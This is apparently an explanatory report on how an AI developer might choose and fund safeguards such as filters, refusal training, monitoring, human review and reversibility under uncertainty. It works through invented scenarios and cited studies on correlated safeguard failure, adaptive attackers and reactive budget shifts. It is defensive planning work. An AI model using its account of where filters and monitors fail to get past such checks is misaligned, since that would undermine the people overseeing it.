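The ranges for two portfolios can overlap even when one always stops more attacks. Attack success ranges from 0.08 to 0.24 for F and from 0.04 to 0.12 for T+F, but in every draw T+F has half the attack success of F. A weak filter raises both figures. The developer should therefore compare portfolios within each draw, because comparing the ranges makes the ranking look less certain than it is.

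The draws must also reflect the tendency of some quantities to be bad at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee used illustrative figures to simulate an AI agent that handles customer sessions for a financial firm. Multiplying the average chance of a harmful action by its average severity and average reach gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The average loss in the simulation was higher, at $1,775, because an attack raises all three together. Attacks occurred in 3 percent of all sessions and in 98 percent of the worst 1 percent.

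Shared uncertainty has a similar effect on safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each let through either 0.2 or 0.6 of attacks, with equal probability, because nobody knows how skilled the attackers are. Each lets through 0.4 on average, and multiplying the averages gives 0.16. But skilled attackers would weaken both safeguards at once, so the pair would let through either 0.04 or 0.36 of attacks, with equal probability, or 0.20 on average.

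Some security-investment studies include uncertain effects without producing a range of results. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (Panda, Panaousis and colleagues, 2020) models security training for a hospital's technical, clinical and administrative staff. It treats the effect of training and the staff time it takes as random variables that differ between groups. The expected loss from a group is the chance that attackers target it, times the value of what its members can access, times the share of attacks that training fails to stop.

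For each safeguard, the researchers first solve a game in which the attacker picks a group and the hospital picks a mix of training levels. They then choose the combination of training plans that minimizes total expected damage within the budget. Against three types of simulated attacker, the plans from the game beat common-sense alternatives in all but one case, where they did at least as well.

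This method finds the best choice on average. It doesn't show how often another choice would have been better, which a hospital unsure of its inputs would also want to know. Panda and colleagues assume that the safeguards are independent, so their model leaves out correlated failure.

### Three scenarios for the worked example

A few scenarios are often easier to discuss than thousands of draws. Suppose the developer in the invented example has a price of harm of 60 and considers three possibilities:

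- In scenario A, the safeguards fail independently. The developer gives this a weight of 0.4.
- In scenario B, failures are correlated, with 0.4 between T and F and 0.1 between F and M. This also has a weight of 0.4.
- In scenario C, failures are correlated as in B, and monitoring costs 8 instead of 4. This has a weight of 0.2.

The total loss is cost plus 60 times attack success. Regret is the loss from a choice in a given scenario minus the loss from the best choice in that scenario.

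| Portfolio (all figures invented) | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Expected loss | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 14.60 | 14.60 | 14.60 | 14.60 | 14.60 | 1.80 |
| T+F | 12.80 | 16.64 | 16.64 | 15.10 | 16.64 | 2.86 |
| F+M | 12.84 | 13.78 | 17.78 | 14.20 | 17.78 | 3.18 |

The table leaves out the other five portfolios because each does worse in every scenario than either F or F+M. For T+M, this assumes that the two safeguards miss the same attacks at least as often as they would by chance.

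A developer that minimises expected loss should buy F+M. One that wants the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret should buy F. T+F is on the frontier in all three scenarios and is the best choice in scenario A, but none of these three rules selects it.

### Why the rules disagree

Compared with F, F+M saves 1.76 units in scenario A and 0.82 in B, but loses 3.18 in C. The expected-loss rule gives C a weight of only 0.2, so the savings outweigh the loss. The worst-case rule ignores how likely C is. If the developer splits the remaining weight equally between A and B, F+M has the lower expected loss until the weight on C reaches about 0.29, so a modest increase in this guessed weight would reverse the choice.

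Minimising expected loss makes most sense when the developer has evidence for its probability weights and can absorb a bad outcome. It is also easier to defend when the developer makes many similar decisions, because good and bad results tend to cancel out. A company choosing safeguards for 20 separate products has a better case for using it than one deciding whether to release a single very dangerous model.

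The worst-case rule is attractive when attackers choose the scenario because it needs no weights. But in this example, the worst case for F+M is a high monitoring bill. Its attack success rate in C is still only 0.08, half the rate for F. The rule therefore selects F, which protects the developer from overspending on monitoring but lets more attacks through. People who would suffer the harm without paying for the safeguards would prefer F+M to F in all three scenarios.

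A hard limit would protect them better than a worst-case rule based on total loss. If attack success had to stay below 0.10 in every scenario, the limit would rule out F, and it would also rule out T+F because of scenarios B and C. F+M would be the cheapest portfolio left.

Minimising maximum regret suits a developer that can't justify its weights but doesn't want to miss large savings. It may also appeal to managers who expect others to judge the decision in hindsight. Its weakness is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a supplier offers a new package with a loss of 11.30 in A and 20 in both B and C. The developer wouldn't buy it, because its maximum regret of 6.22 is the highest of the four options. But its low loss in A raises F's maximum regret to 3.30, so the rule now selects T+F, at 2.86, instead of F.

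Both the worst case and the maximum regret depend on the list of scenarios. F looks safe here because none of the three scenarios makes the filter less effective. Suppose a fourth scenario keeps the costs and correlations of B, but attackers adapt and get 30% of their attacks past the filter instead of 20%. The loss from F rises to 19.40, and the loss from F+M to 15.84. With this scenario included, F+M has the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret of any portfolio. Before relying on either rule, the developer should check that its list includes a serious failure of each safeguard it might buy.

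### What information is worth

The value of information is how much expected loss would fall if the developer learned an uncertain quantity before choosing. Without more information, F+M has the lowest expected loss, 14.20. If the developer knew which scenario was true, it would buy T+F in A, F+M in B and F in C. Its expected loss would be 0.4 × 12.80 + 0.4 × 13.78 + 0.2 × 14.60, or 13.55. Knowing the scenario is therefore worth 0.65 units, and the developer shouldn't pay more than that for any study of these uncertainties.

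Knowing only the cost of monitoring is worth 0.64. At a cost of 4 the developer would buy F+M, and at 8 it would buy F alone. Knowing only whether failures are correlated is worth 0.32. The developer would buy T+F if failures were independent. If they were correlated, it would buy F alone, because monitoring might still be expensive.

These values can't be added together. Once the developer knows what monitoring costs, learning whether failures are correlated is worth only about 0.02. If monitoring is cheap, F+M is either the best choice or within 0.04 units of it. If monitoring is expensive, only scenario C remains, and in that scenario failures are correlated. So this developer should find out the price of monitoring before it pays for experiments on combined safeguards, even though the correlation has a large effect on attack success. With other figures, the order could be reversed.

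Real studies can also be wrong. Suppose a pilot project identifies the true cost of monitoring 80 percent of the time, whether that cost is high or low. If it indicates a high cost, the chance that monitoring costs 8 rises from 20 to 50 percent, and the developer should buy F. If it indicates a low cost, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and the developer should buy F+M. The pilot is worth 0.30, less than half the value of knowing the cost for certain.

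The developer might also learn the cost by buying monitoring and cancelling it if it proves too expensive. Suppose costs and harms build up evenly over a year, and the developer knows the true cost after three months. In scenario C, it would pay for F+M for one quarter and F for the other three, which gives a loss of 15.40 instead of 17.78. The expected loss of F+M falls to 13.73 and its maximum regret to 0.80, so it is now the best choice on both measures. F is still the best choice only under the worst-case rule.

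A right to cancel therefore removes much of the disagreement between the rules. Such a right is more realistic for a monitoring contract than for refusal training, because the developer can't recover computing already used for training.

### What must be true for a safeguard to pay

In break-even analysis, the developer works out what would have to be true for a safeguard to be worth its cost, then judges whether that is plausible. *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a topic page from the American research organisation RAND, describes an October 2025 report that applies this reasoning to AI. The report considers what must be true for different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth their costs.

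In the invented example, F leaves attack success at 0.16. At a price of harm of 60, monitoring that costs 4 must lower this by at least 4/60, or 0.067, to be worth its cost. That means stopping at least 42 percent of the attacks that get past the filter. Monitoring stops 60 percent in scenario A and about half in B, so it is worth its cost in both. If it costs 8, it has to stop 83 percent, far more than it does in any scenario.

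Adding refusal training to the filter costs 3. To justify that cost, it has to stop at least 31 percent of the attacks that get past the filter. It stops 50 percent when failures are independent but only 10 percent when they are correlated. The developer only needs a test that shows whether refusal training stops more or less than about a third of these attacks, not an exact measurement of the correlation.

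The developer can work out a break-even cost in the same way. Monitoring is worth adding to the filter if it costs less than 5.8 units when failures are independent, or less than 4.8 when they are correlated. If a supplier made a firm offer of 4.5 units, monitoring would be worth adding in either case.

The break-even cost of one safeguard depends on which others are already in place. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening in a year, for an expected loss of $20 million. Halving its probability through prevention is worth $10 million a year, and so is halving the damage through a faster response. But both together are worth only $15 million, because each reduces the expected loss that the other would halve. A developer that had already paid for prevention should spend at most $5 million a year on the response.

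Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, starting from how much people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of death. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of output each year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

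If the spending removed only a fifth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify about 1 percent of output a year. Jones's full model supports spending at least that much in most of the cases considered, even with no weight given to future generations. This argument is about the total a society should spend, so a developer would still have to work out how to divide its own share among safeguards.

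Break-even analysis can also test an efficient frontier whose inputs are weak. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) define an efficient frontier of total cost against expected loss for different levels of automation. Expected loss is the chance that a system fails, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. They show that an organisation should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on preventing failures lowers expected loss as much as the last dollar spent on containing them.

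Their main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90 percent chance that a failure causes harm. They calculate that human oversight would reduce the expected loss to $74 million if it lowered this chance to 15 percent, while testing would reduce the expected loss to $45 million if it lowered the chance of failure to 10 percent.

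Testing looks better than oversight, but the ranking depends on their assumed effects. Oversight would be better if it lowered the chance of harm below about 9 percent, or if testing left the chance of failure above about 16 percent. The incident does not show whether either condition would hold.

The initial failure probability is even less reliable. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from this one loss to a probability of 98 percent per update, but a firm whose updates failed that often would be unlikely to have survived until the accident. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, oversight would save $375,000 per update, and a programme costing $5 million a year, the top of their suggested range, would pay for itself with 14 or more updates a year. At 1 in 100,000, it would take more than 1,300. Srivastava and Sah recommend updating the estimates as incident data accumulate, and the failure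 rate needs this most.

### Robust optimisation with several limits

With many possible levels of each safeguard, a developer can't compare every portfolio by hand. Robust optimisation finds the cheapest portfolio that stays within stated limits in every scenario on a list. Nagaraj and Lee work through a numerical case for their simulated customer-service agent, again with illustrative inputs. The firm can buy three kinds of control:

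- Human review, at 1.0 per unit, checks the agent's actions and blocks harmful ones.
- Reversibility, at 1.2 per unit, makes actions easier to undo and limits how far damage can spread.
- Prevention, at 4.0 for full coverage, makes a class of irreversible actions impossible, such as large transfers to outside accounts.

One of the adverse scenarios is a baseline, and each of the others makes one thing worse: twice as many attacks, 1.6 times the reach of each harmful action, twice the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, or 1.5 times the chance of harm at each step of a session. In every scenario, the firm must keep financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches within separate limits, and the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per session.

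The first three limits apply to expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 1 percent of sessions. A simpler limit could apply to the harm that only 1 percent of sessions exceed, but it would not account for how much harm those sessions cause. In the simulation with no controls, that threshold was about $17,000, and sessions above it lost an average of about $166,000. Adding review and reversibility eventually brought the threshold below the $2,500 limit, but the average stayed above that limit because neither control could recover an irreversible transfer.

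The cheapest portfolio that meets all the limits has 2.01 units of review, 2.42 of reversibility and 0.991 of prevention, at a total cost of 8.88. Prevention is close to its maximum even though it is the most expensive control, because no other control in this model reduces irreversible harm. The data and compliance limits are hardest to meet when attacks double, while the financial limit is hardest to meet when catastrophes double. A firm that planned for only one of these scenarios could fail to meet a limit in the other.

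Nagaraj and Lee also calculate shadow prices, the amount the firm would save per unit by relaxing a limit slightly. The shadow price is 0.48 for data exposure and 0.30 for compliance breaches. These prices hold only for small changes. By their formula, relaxing the data limit by a full unit, from 2.5 to 3.5, would save about 0.40 rather than 0.48.

A shadow price is the cost the firm would save by loosening one of its own limits by one unit. If its managers think that one more unit of data exposure would do far more damage than 0.48 units of cost, they should tighten that limit. The limit on catastrophes has a shadow price of zero because the financial limit already requires coverage of 0.9915, more than the 0.9037 that the catastrophe limit alone would require. The firm could therefore tighten the catastrophe limit somewhat at no extra cost, and it probably should, because a chance of 1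 in 1,000 per session would allow 1,000 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year.

The portfolio is robust only against the scenarios on the list. Nagaraj and Lee leave out a coordinated campaign, in which the attacker makes everything moderately worse at once, because they assume it would cost the attacker too much. But in their earlier simulation, they describe this campaign as the realistic worst case. It exceeded every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in that simulation, though the portfolio tested there had no prevention and less review and reversibility than this one.

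Protection against a worse scenario might not be very expensive in this model. If the campaign doubled the worst-case data exposure and compliance breaches on the list, meeting the same limits would cost about 1.4 units (16 percent) more by the formula. Almost none of the increase would go to prevention, which is already near its maximum. Costs rise slowly because each unit of review or reversibility removes a fixed share of the remaining harm, however much the firm has already bought. A developer whose safeguards have weaker returns at high spending would pay much more.

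### Moving the budget after attacks

A developer can also choose a portfolio, watch what attackers do and then move money between safeguards. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) studies when this works as well as planning in advance. It represents a system as an attack graph, whose links are the steps an attacker can take. Money spent on a link makes that step more expensive for the attacker, and some links cost more to defend than others.

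In their example, an attacker can break into a company's web server and from there into its database, which is more valuable. If the defender spends the whole budget protecting the database, the attacker can take the server at no cost. If the defender spends it all on the server, an attacker who continues to the database gains five times the cost of the attack. The defender does best by splitting the budget equally between the two, which limits the attacker's gain to the cost of the attack.

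A defender that doesn't know what attackers want can approach this split by learning from attacks. Under Barth and colleagues' rule, the defender starts with no information and spends nothing until the first attack. After each attack, the defender increases the weight of every link the attacker used, with a larger increase for links that are cheaper to defend, and then divides the budget in proportion to the weights.

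Suppose attackers can reach a model through a public chat service or a business access tier, both equally easy to defend, and each attack multiplies the weight of its route by 1.25. After three attacks through the chat service and one through the business tier, the chat service gets 61 percent of the budget. Another attack there raises its share to 66 percent. The defender keeps the rest on the business tier, because moving everything to the last place attacked would leave the other route open. In the full rule, the multiplier shrinks over time, so later attacks move less money.

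The guarantee limits how much more the attacker can profit on average under this rule than against the best fixed division of the budget, which the defender could have chosen only with full knowledge of the system. The gap shrinks towards zero as attacks accumulate. With ten equally defensible links, the formula gives a gap of at most 14 percent of the budget per attack after 100 attacks and about 4 percent after 1,000. The guarantee holds whether or not the attacker is rational, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget.

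The learning rule can do much better than planning on poor information. If one of ten similar targets holds everything of value and the defender doesn't know which, spreading the money equally gives the attacker ten times the return it would get against an informed defender. The learning rule gradually moves the money to the valuable target and avoids spending on defenses against attacks that nobody attempts.

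The developer must be able to detect attacks and move money quickly. It can't adjust its spending in response to an attack that nobody has detected, and Anthropic missed one by its own model for about three months. A developer can raise a filter's sensitivity in a day, but it can't recover the money already spent on computing for refusal training and use it to hire reviewers.

The main objection is that a catastrophic attack may leave the defender no chance to adjust. If the first successful attack helps to cause an epidemic, learning which route the attacker used does little good. Barth and colleagues accept this limit and apply their result only where the defender can survive a number of attacks. Their guarantee also concerns averages, and the total extra profit it allows the attacker keeps growing, from about 14 times the budget after 100 attacks to 37 times after 1,000.

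A developer could still learn about catastrophic attacks before one succeeds. The rule responds to the route the attacker used, whether or not the attack worked, so blocked attempts and attacks by hired testers could also guide spending. But testers may not choose the same routes as real attackers, and the guarantee covers only the attacks the defender observes. It would be safer to set aside enough money for fixed protection against catastrophic aims and move only the rest in response to attacks.
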